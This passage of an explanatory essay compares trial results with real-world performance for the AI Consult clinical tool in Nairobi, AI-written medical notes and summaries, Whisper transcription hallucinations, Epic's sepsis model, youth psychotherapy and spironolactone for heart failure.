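| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

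In the first month, clinicians mostly ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, including in the control group, where the software ran in the background without showing its results. The share started at 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve the problems than those who couldn't.

Penda then found several practical causes. The system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so engineers rewrote the code to return a response in under three seconds on average. Some alerts called for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines, when it was too late to change a prescription, so managers coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool,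 and every clinician with access received a score for unresolved alerts, ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% in the control group.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month, after AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts did not yet appear reliably on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

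Korom and colleagues conclude that active coaching made the tool more effective. The fall in unresolved alerts supports this, because the control group's rate did not change. The error rates are less conclusive, because a gap as large as the one between 4% and 13% would arise by chance about 7% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals. Penda also changed the software and the coaching within a few weeks of each other, so the study can't separate their effects.

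### Better care or better notes?

The published figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% and 49%, respectively. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* praises the study but warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement.

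Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error. As with OpenAI's automated grader, though, rating errors that are equally common in both groups would make the improvement look smaller. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note in the AI group had 600 characters, compared with 490 in the control group. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where the rating depends most on what the clinician writes down. But the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes explain less easily.

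Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did (19–22%, compared with 13%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge a possible reason for the difference. A language model had already checked the notes during the visit, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model would rate highly.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Both organisations stood to gain from a favourable result, though random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far their interests could influence the findings.

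The evidence on patient outcomes was inconclusive. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of good care, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). The median visit was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

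### The 2026 report on patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

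The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

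The raw rates and the adjusted estimate favour different groups, which is unusual. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics (one clinic had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group), so some adjustment was necessary. But an estimate that depends this heavily on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

The result is compatible with the earlier fall in errors. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors had, the rate would go from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting that drop would take roughly 130,000 patients, calculated with the standard sample-size formula and the trial's own adjustment for patients who share a clinician. Clinicians in the control group may also have performed better than usual, because some of them had presumably used AI Consult in the earlier study and learned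 from it.

Two weeks is also too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect. If the officer had missed it, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the notes of 2,000 visits and found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the AI group. The University of Birmingham took its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, from this finding, although the physicians were again judging notes. The trial found no clear improvement on more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children, but some of these groups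 were small.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial gave clinicians no added incentives to use the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use may have weakened its effect on patients.

### The same model in different hands

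The Oxford and Nairobi studies differed in nearly every other way, but both used GPT-4o, so a better model can't explain why only one of the tools seemed to help.

| | Oxford study | AI Consult, 2025 study | AI Consult, later trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Member of the public | Clinical officer | Clinical officer |
| What the model sees | Whatever the user types | The clinician's notes, automatically | The clinician's notes, automatically |
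| Support for users | Instructions for the task | Training, coaching and personal scores | No added incentives |
| Outcome | Right condition and right action in written scenarios | Errors that physicians saw in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result compared with no AI tool | Worse on conditions, no different on action | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

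The interface probably matters a great deal. Oxford participants had to decide what to tell the chatbot and which of its suggestions to believe, without medical training. A clinical officer records symptoms as part of the job and makes an initial decision before AI Consult comments on it. If the tool misses an error, the patient usually gets the care the clinician would have given anyway.

The choice of outcome may also exaggerate the contrast. The 2025 study counted errors in notes, and AI Consult has no proven benefit either when the measure is whether patients recovered.

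OpenAI uses the term "model-implementation gap" for the difference between what models can do and how people use them in practice. The first weeks in Nairobi fit the term, because good alerts had little effect until Penda changed the software and the way clinicians worked. The Oxford study fits it less well, because the models were part of the problem, and about two-thirds of the conditions the chatbots suggested were not on the doctors' list.

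Neither case shows how much a more accurate model would help. In Nairobi, the estimated reduction in treatment errors tripled while the clinics kept using GPT-4o. If Penda had switched to a newer model that March, people could easily have credited the new model with the same improvement.

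## Hospital records: AI summaries and notes under test and in use

AI Consult comments on notes that a clinician has written. Other tools write notes from a transcript of the consultation or summarise a patient's existing record. In one controlled test of AI-written notes, doctors found hallucinations in about 1.5% of the sentences. In a group of seven hospitals, an automated check flagged about 12% of the facts in AI-written summaries. The two figures count different things, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of moving from the laboratory to the ward.

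### Nearly 13,000 sentences from mock consultations

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts or workflows, each producing 25 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also looked for clinically relevant parts of the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

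The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The omission rate was just over twice the hallucination rate, but because transcripts have far more sentences than notes, there were about nine times as many omissions, with 3.8 per note compared with 0.4 hallucinated sentences. Hallucinations were more often serious. The doctors judged that 44% of them could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 17% of the omissions.

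A doctor reads a whole note, so the share of notes with an error matters more than the share of sentences with one. The formula used earlier for claims and answers, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, converts the sentence error rate into the note error rate.

| | Share of sentences | Expected share of 20-sentence notes | Expected share at the study's average length (29 sentences) | Highest possible share of the study's notes |
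|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 1.47% | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| A major hallucination | 0.65% | 12% | 17% | 19% |

The middle two columns assume that errors are independent, so the true shares would be lower if errors cluster in the same notes. The last column doesn't depend on that assumption, because 191 hallucinated sentences can appear in at most 191 of the 450 notes. A hospital manager who hears "1.5%" might expect one flawed note in 67, but the correct figure could be one in three or four.

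### The same model with different instructions

The 1.47% is an average over workflows of very different quality. In one experiment, GPT-4 produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. When Asgari and colleagues had it break each transcript into a list of facts before writing the note, hallucinations rose to 54 and omissions rose from 138 to 235. This second experiment accounts for 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. In another, GPT-4 filled in a structured form and produced 3 hallucinations.

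Rewriting the prompts helped most with omissions. One revised prompt told GPT-4 to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" if the transcript didn't give the status of a problem. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Over four versions of the structured form, major omissions fell from 61 to none, but hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. Both drops in hallucinations could easily be due to chance.

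Asgari and colleagues also compared successive prompts on the same consultations, so a prompt could suit those conversations better than new ones. The best of 18 results is also usually due partly to luck. A clinic that adopted the best-scoring prompt should expect somewhat more errors than the study found, even if its patients talked exactly like the actors.

They conclude that their best workflows make fewer errors than doctors do. An earlier study had found about one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. Their own comparison gave this conclusion less support, since clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. The 450 notes appear to include 25 from these clinicians, so the 1.47% may not be a rate for GPT-4 alone. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from its product.

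### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Bodanki, Sakhuja and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into Epic's electronic health record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes their August 2026 preprint. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system.

An automated detector split each of 671 summaries into single facts, called "atomic content units", and flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units as hallucinated. The average summary had about 60 units, about seven of them flagged, so most summaries had at least one flagged unit unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few. The headline's "twelve percent of time" could wrongly suggest that 88% of summaries were fine.

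The researchers checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries, where it agreed with them on 96.95% of 295 units. Because they disagreed on only about 3% of units, the detector's rate on those summaries can't differ from the physicians' rate by more than about 3 percentage points. If the detector were equally accurate on the other summaries, physicians would have put the rate between about 9% and 15%, but five summaries are too few to be confident that it was. Another problem, which *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) points out, is that the medical records used to check facts can themselves be noisy.

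On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because a good summary of a hospital stay doesn't need every old note. How often the unused notes contained something the doctor needed matters more, and a hallucination rate doesn't measure that. In the mock consultations, omissions were much more common than hallucinations even though GPT-4 had the entire conversation.

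When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Both versions can be accurate, but a doctor who generates the summary again may get different facts. Asgari and colleagues chose settings that make GPT-4's output as repeatable as possible, so their test largely excluded this variation.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The average summary had about seven flagged facts, so it's worrying that nearly half were willing to rely on it. Yesil Science instead presents the 45.9% figure as a sign of distrust.

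### Why the two rates can't be subtracted

| | Mock consultations | Seven hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | One conversation | A patient's record |
| System | GPT-4, 18 experiments | Epic IP Insights |
| What was counted | Sentences | Single facts |
| Who judged | Two doctors and a senior clinician | Automated detector |
| Hallucination rate | 1.47% | 11.79% |
| Average hallucinations per document | 0.4 | 7.1 |

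Converting the figures to the same unit widens the gap. If every sentence in the hospital summaries contained three facts (an invented figure) and errors were independent, 31% of the sentences would contain a flagged fact. That would be about 21 times the rate in the mock consultations, instead of eight times. If errors clustered in the same sentences, the rate would be lower, but not below 11.79%.

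So the choice of unit doesn't explain why the hospital rate is higher. The task might, because a record contains notes by many people over a long period, some of them outdated or contradictory. The grader or the product might also explain it. To isolate the effect of the setting, someone would have to test the same tool on mock and real patients and use the same graders for both.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used Asgari and colleagues' method in a 290-bed Japanese hospital. The researchers warn against comparing their results directly with Asgari's 1.47%, because the language, document type and AI system all differed. They also couldn't find out which version of the model the vendor was using.

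Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. It cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their system on data from institutions or populations not used to develop it. Hospitals therefore have few published figures that apply to their own patients.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

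These rates describe the model's output before a doctor could correct it. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot led by NYU Langone Health in which residents (doctors in training) edited AI-written summaries for 100 general medicine admissions less than physician-written ones. But the senior physicians who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The amount of editing would therefore have been a misleading measure of quality.

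Stanford researchers reached a more reassuring result in a ten-week pilot on a ward with 11 senior physicians, who received AI drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. Epocrates quotes the researchers' conclusion that such tools may be used "with minimal safety risk". But the safety results came from the physicians' own reports, which can't include errors they missed. The physicians also misjudged the time they saved. According to TechTarget, nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

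Simple feedback buttons have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate errors from other complaints. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that physicians using another record-based tool rated 133 of 208 summaries positive and 75 negative. The negative ratings (36%) included complaints that the summary was too long or repetitive, so that figure isn't an error rate.

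### Whisper's invented sentences

A tool that listens to a consultation must transcribe the speech before a language model can write the note. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview recordings through it in spring 2023 and found hallucinations in 187 (1.4%). One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a line about softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Of the 187 transcripts with hallucinations, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as invented violence or a made-up health condition.

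Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of recordings of a control group. People with aphasia pause more, and Whisper was more likely to hallucinate in recordings with longer silences. It produced 1.4 times as many hallucinations per recording for speakers with aphasia as for the control group, but their recordings were about twice as long and contained fewer words. By rough calculation, it produced 0.7 times as many hallucinations per hour of audio for speakers with aphasia and 1.9 times as many per word. The rate per word is probably the most relevant for a patient who needs to get a particular message across.

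OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, only 12 (6%) still produced hallucinations. Some recordings chosen for past hallucinations would pass a retest even without an update, but this explains little of the drop, because a recording that produced a hallucination in one of the spring runs did so in the other about 80% of the time. Among 250 recordings drawn at random from the full set, only one produced a new hallucination.

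They found no comparable hallucinations when they ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. This comparison is weakened more because the recordings were chosen for Whisper's past failures on them. A competitor that hallucinated just as often as Whisper, but on unrelated recordings, would have had about a 7% chance of producing no hallucinations on these 187.

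Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. They started from 6,185 longer recordings, without first selecting those on which Whisper failed, and again found hallucinations only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed 56 by hand (at least 0.9% of recordings), 53 of them in recordings of speakers with aphasia. The rate per recording was more than seven times as high for people with aphasia as for other speakers, compared with 1.4 times in the first study, even though both studies tested the same product on interviews from the same archive. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they can't show whether the November update reduced the disparity.

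Mei and colleagues also cite an Associated Press report that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. That figure measures how widely clinicians used the technology, not how often it invented something in their notes. The interviews can't establish that rate, because a medical product may process the audio differently and retelling Cinderella, as people did in the interviews, is unlike talking to a doctor.

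*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 86.88% of clips that contained no speech, and that adjusting the model's internal signals cut the rate to 27.33%. An earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40.3% for the same version on other non-speech audio. These rates are far higher than the roughly 1% found in interviews because any text produced for a clip without speech is an error. The two-thirds reduction would help in a clinic to the extent that Whisper's errors there arise during silence or background noise. The link with pauses suggests that many do, but most pauses in a consultation, unlike the test clips, have speech on either side.

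### The Epic sepsis model and its second version

Hospitals had already faced the problem of external validity with software that doesn't write text. Epic's sepsis model uses a patient's record to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, and it identified only 33% of the sepsis cases.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. A common measure for such models is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. External tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore could not have relied on another hospital's result to judge whether the product would be useful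 or worthless for its own patients.

The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model used fixed weights. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second version, released in November 2022, learns from local data. In a test on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, the second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. It did much better than the first version outside the developer's own tests, but the exact gain can't be calculated because the two versions' AUC ranges come from different hospitals.

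*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which reports that test, also found that a low proportion of alerts were correct and that the alerts placed a heavy burden on staff. A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model catches 40 of them but also raises an alert for 15% of the others, it will produce 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones.

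The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Local training makes this more important, because two hospitals that buy the second version end up with different models.

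## Psychological therapies: results in trials and in ordinary clinics

In *Bridging the Gap Between Laboratory and Clinic in Child and Adolescent Psychotherapy*, Weisz, Donenberg and colleagues (1995) reported that therapy for young people had a large average benefit in research studies and almost none in ordinary clinics. In later trials that randomly assigned young people to either a therapy with good trial evidence or usual care, the tested therapy had a modest advantage. These results could mean that therapies lose most of their effect in practice, or much less, depending on what the comparison groups received.

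### What an effect size measures

Studies of therapy use many different questionnaires, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale called the effect size:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and reviewers set the sign of the effect size so that a positive number means a benefit. Suppose two groups of children start with the same average score on an anxiety questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The treated children improve by 13 points, and children on a waiting list improve by 5. The effect size is the 8-point difference divided by 10, or 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large (0.5 is medium and 0.2 small). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated child ends up less anxious than 79% of the children on the waiting list.

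If the comparison group gets another therapy instead of waiting, and improves by 10 points, the effect size is only 0.3, even though the treated children still improve by 13. The average treated child is then better off than only 62% of the comparison group.

### Large effects in research, almost none in nine clinic studies

By 1995, four broad meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) had covered more than 300 studies of therapy for young people. The average effect size was 0.77. But Weisz and colleagues pointed out that most of these studies didn't resemble ordinary practice. Researchers often recruited children who had not sought treatment, chose those with one or two specific problems, and trained the therapists in a single method just beforehand.

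They then searched 23 journals for studies that compared referred children, treated by practising clinicians as part of a clinic's normal service, with an untreated or placebo group, and found only nine. The effect sizes ranged from −0.40 to 0.29 and averaged 0.01, so the average child who had therapy at a clinic did no better than one who had none. Weisz, Weiss and Donenberg had already reported in *The Lab Versus the Clinic* that most clinic studies showed no significant effect.

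The nine studies were mostly old and weak. Seven of them appeared in 1972 or earlier, the oldest in 1942. Only two assigned children at random. Five compared treated children with children who had dropped out of the clinic, which could hide a real benefit if some families left because the problem had cleared up. (If the most troubled families left, it would do the opposite.)

The 0.77 is probably also too high, because small and large studies count equally toward it. In the newest of the four meta-analyses, giving more weight to more precise results lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.54. *Meta-analysis of Psychotherapy for Autistic Youth* reports that Weisz, Ugueto and colleagues (2017) later pooled 447 studies with newer methods and found an average of 0.46.

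A more basic problem is that the clinics mostly weren't using the therapies that researchers had tested. About half of the research studies used behaviour modification, and another 22% used cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on both thoughts and behaviour. Only 1% tested psychodynamic therapy, which looks for unconscious causes, yet 59% of child clinicians in a survey considered it useful most or all of the time. Comparing 0.77 with 0.01 is therefore a little like comparing one language model's benchmark score with another model's results in real use. Parents could learn something from the comparison about what to expect from a clinic, but not how much less effective a given therapy becomes when a clinic adopts it.

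### Patients, settings and methods

Weisz and colleagues tested eight possible reasons for the gap, using 103 of the research studies. Five made no significant difference: the year of publication, whether researchers or professional clinicians gave the therapy, whether therapists had special training just before the study, whether the therapy focused on one kind of problem, and whether it followed a set structure. The other three did:

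| Comparison | Average effect sizes | After adjusting for the other two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited children / children who needed treatment anyway | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.13 |
| Research setting / clinic | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| Behavioural / other methods | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.14 |

The setting no longer made a difference after adjustment, which suggests that clinics did worse because they saw different children and used different methods. The two remaining differences add up to 0.59, more than the weighted average of 0.54, so on these figures patients and methods alone could explain the entire gap.

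The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, because the studies also differed in many other ways. None of the eight factors was significant when the researchers weighted every study equally, and they present the tests partly to illustrate how others might look for causes.

The eight tests also leave out researcher allegiance. Researchers may get better results for a therapy they developed or favour, for example by delivering it with more care or choosing a weak comparison. If allegiance inflates trial results, therapies lose less of their benefit in practice than they appear to.

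### Tested therapies against usual care

A fairer comparison randomly assigns patients from one pool to a tested therapy or to usual care. *Evidence-Based Youth Psychotherapies Versus Usual Clinical Care* (Weisz, Jensen-Doss and Hawley, 2006) pooled 32 such trials and found an average effect size of 0.30 in favour of the tested therapies. *Performance of Evidence-Based Youth Psychotherapies Compared With Usual Clinical Care* (Weisz, Kuppens and colleagues, 2013) pooled 52 and found an average of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.38).

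The two papers describe this advantage with different percentages. In the 2006 paper, the average young person who had a tested therapy was better off than 62% of those in usual care. The 2013 paper gives a 58% chance that a randomly chosen young person who had a tested therapy did better than a randomly chosen one in usual care. Both percentages correspond to an effect size of about 0.3, so the lower one doesn't mean the advantage had shrunk. The second meta-analysis includes some of the same trials as the first, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

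The advantage was smaller, at 0.14 (0.02 to 0.26), in the ten trials from the most recent decade that had more than 100 participants. It was also smaller when someone other than the young people and their parents reported the outcome. Families who have put months into a therapy may be inclined to see an improvement, or the improvement may be real but confined to home. The advantage was also smaller in trials outside North America. Critics had predicted this because the therapies came from North American culture, but better usual care in other countries would have the same effect.

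The two papers disagree about whether the advantage depends on the severity of patients' problems. The 2006 analysis found that the advantage was no smaller among more severe cases. The 2013 analysis, which included more trials, found a smaller advantage in studies where every participant had problems serious enough for a diagnosis, and no significant advantage in studies of clinically referred patients. The later result fits the 1995 finding about recruited children. It is also more worrying for clinics, because they treat referred patients.

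### How much of the drop comes from the comparison group?

*Principle-Guided Psychotherapy for Children and Adolescents (FIRST)*, a plan for a trial in outpatient clinics, cites an average effect of 0.726 across three decades of trials and 0.295 when therapy was compared with usual care in practice settings. It calls this drop an "implementation cliff". But most of the trials behind figures like 0.726 compared therapy with a waiting list or no treatment, so the drop reflects a change in comparison group as well as setting.

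Simple arithmetic can separate the two. Let T be the benefit of a tested therapy over no treatment in a trial, L the part of it that disappears in ordinary practice, and u the benefit of usual care over no treatment. The advantage over usual care is then

T − L − u

If T is 0.726 and the result is 0.295, L and u must add up to about 0.43. The tested therapy has lost 0.43, or 59% of its effect, if usual care does nothing, and has lost nothing if usual care has an effect of 0.43. Anyone who believes usual care is useless therefore cannot attribute the drop to usual care being a tougher comparison.

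The evidence on u is poor. By 2006 the number of comparisons between usual care and a control group had grown from nine to 14, and the average effect was still near zero. For depressed adolescents, *Effectiveness of usual-care cognitive-behavioral therapy for adolescents with depressive disorders* cites an analysis in which routine therapy had an effect of 0.18 compared with no treatment and 0.28 compared with a waiting list, neither of which was statistically significant. The loss would be about 35% if u were 0.18 and about 21% if u were 0.28. This calculation assumes similar patients throughout, which the 1995 tests give reason to doubt. Still, a loss of between a fifth and three-fifths seems more likely than no loss or a total one.

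For adults with depression, *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* reports an average effect size of 0.66 compared with a waiting list and 0.52 compared with usual care. Changing the comparison group might therefore lower an effect size by about a fifth, though the estimates are too uncertain to give an exact difference.

*Effectiveness of Psychotherapy for Internalising Symptoms in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis of therapy for anxiety and depression in routine settings, found that young people improved more with therapy than in comparison groups without active treatment. The effects looked smaller than in research trials, particularly for anxiety, where earlier reviews of such trials had found averages of around 0.7. But over 80% of the routine-care trials compared therapy with usual care, a placebo or another active treatment, so the reviewers do not treat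 the gap as a measure of how much effectiveness the therapies lose in routine care.

### Manuals, supervision and the number of sessions

Another common explanation is that clinicians in ordinary practice depart from the therapy's original design. How closely they follow it is called treatment fidelity, and researchers try to secure it with manuals, training and supervision. In 2006, Weisz and colleagues checked whether these measures explained the tested therapies' advantage over usual care. They also checked whether the amount of treatment explained it, because patients in the tested therapies had received more treatment in 25 of 35 comparisons.

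| Feature of the tested therapy | Effect size with it | Effect size without it |
|---|---|---|
| More treatment than usual care | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Manual | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Training before the therapy began | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Supervision or checks on adherence | 0.26 | 0.32 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and two were in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. This doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant, because the researchers planned the tests to detect a difference of 0.50 between groups of trials, and the whole advantage over usual care was only 0.30. Using a manual could have produced a third of that advantage without the tests detecting it. Reporting also varied, so some trials in the right-hand column may have used supervision without mentioning it.

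Following a treatment manual more closely might make results worse for some patients. *Principle-Guided Psychotherapy* argues that many standard therapies are long, follow a fixed order of sessions and deal with only one disorder or a few related problems. A therapist who sticks closely to the manual may have little room to respond when a depressed teenager is expelled from school.

For adults, the argument has centred on the number of sessions. Hansen, Lambert and Forman compared trials with routine care in 2002. Gray objected that the last score was recorded before the end of the final session, so any later improvement would be missed, and that the patients who were worst at the start improved a great deal. In their reply, *The psychotherapy dose effect in naturalistic settings revisited*, Hansen, Lambert and Forman maintain that even after allowing for these points, patients in routine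 care receive less treatment than those in trials and improve less.

Having fewer sessions may not be why patients in ordinary clinics improve less than patients in trials. National Elf Service's *Do you need more psychotherapy to get better?* discusses a 2015 study by Stiles and colleagues, in which the number of sessions did not predict improvement the way the dose of a drug would. One explanation is that patients stop when they feel well enough, so quick responders have few sessions and slow responders have many. Extra sessions could then help every patient who has them, even if the number of sessions does not correlate with improvement. Ending everyone's therapy after six sessions could therefore do harm that no one would predict from such data.

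### What a clinic can learn from its own records

Weisz and colleagues recommended in 1995 that clinics record how patients are doing before and after treatment. This routine outcome measurement covers a clinic's actual patients, including those a trial would exclude, but it has no comparison group.

The study of depressed adolescents mentioned above cites two analyses that show how much this matters. In one, a review, young people in routine care improved by 0.89 standard deviations between the start and end of treatment. In the other, the effect of routine therapy compared with no treatment was 0.18. The two figures come from different patients and the first rests on poor data, so subtracting one from the other would be unwise. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway, so a clinic that reported only the change from before to after would attribute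 all of that improvement to its treatment.

Missing scores can add to the error. If patients who are doing badly leave before the final questionnaire, the average improvement among the rest will be higher than the average for all patients. A clinic can reduce this problem by collecting a score at every session, so that it has a recent score for anyone who leaves.

### When therapies keep their effect

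Some therapies did very well outside research settings. While searching for clinic studies, Weisz and colleagues also found ten studies in which hospitals or residential homes added a specific therapy to their standard programme for only some of the young people. Most of the therapists were practising clinicians, and some of the patients were probably more disturbed than those in the nine clinic studies. The average effect was 0.76, almost the same as in research. Most of these ten studies used behavioural methods, unlike most of the nine clinic studies.

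This is good evidence that therapy can succeed with practising clinicians and with seriously troubled patients. It is weaker evidence that therapy could succeed in an outpatient clinic because, as Weisz and colleagues note, residents are a captive audience and the institution shields them from disorganised families and bad company. Unpublished results may also be less impressive. The 2006 meta-analysis includes three dissertations in which young people in inpatient, residential or day treatment received an added therapy. The effect was 0.48 in one and −0.25 in another. The third tested two therapies, with effects of −0.86 and −0.51. Each dissertation had between 13 and 26 participants, so chance could explain much of the spread.

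The advantage of therapy over usual care seems to last after treatment ends. In the 2013 meta-analysis, it was almost identical at the end of therapy and at follow-up, an average of 31 weeks later.

The loss of benefit outside trials was therefore smallest where an institution delivered a specific, mostly behavioural therapy to patients who reliably attended. It was probably largest for referred outpatients with diagnosed disorders, for whom the tested therapies had no significant advantage over usual care. These conclusions apply mainly to young people, and 29 of the 32 trials in the 2006 analysis concerned delinquency, substance abuse or conduct problems. An adult who seeks help for panic attacks may well get more of the benefit found in trials than a teenager whom a court sends to therapy.

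## Spironolactone for heart failure, and how far the medical comparison carries

A tablet contains the same drug in a trial and in an ordinary clinic, whereas therapists can depart from a manual. The drug's effects can still change after the trial, because doctors give it to different patients or follow them up less closely. This happened with spironolactone, an old diuretic that many more doctors began to prescribe for heart failure in 1999.

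### What the 1999 trial tested

Spironolactone helps the body shed salt and water but makes it retain potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, or hyperkalaemia, can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The risk is higher for people with poor kidney function and for people taking ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure.

*The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999) reports the RALES trial, which randomly assigned 1,663 patients with severe heart failure to spironolactone or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of 24 months, because the drug was working. By then 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group. Allowing for the timing of the deaths, the risk of death was 30% lower with spironolactone (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). There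 was about one fewer death for every nine patients treated.

The drug's American label, FDA's *Aldactone spironolactone tablets, USP*, describes the safeguards in the RALES trial. The trial excluded anyone whose potassium was above 5.0 milliequivalents per litre. It also excluded people whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was above 2.5 milligrams per decilitre or had recently risen by a quarter. Patients had blood tests every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and then every six months. The average dose at the end of the trial was 26 mg a day.

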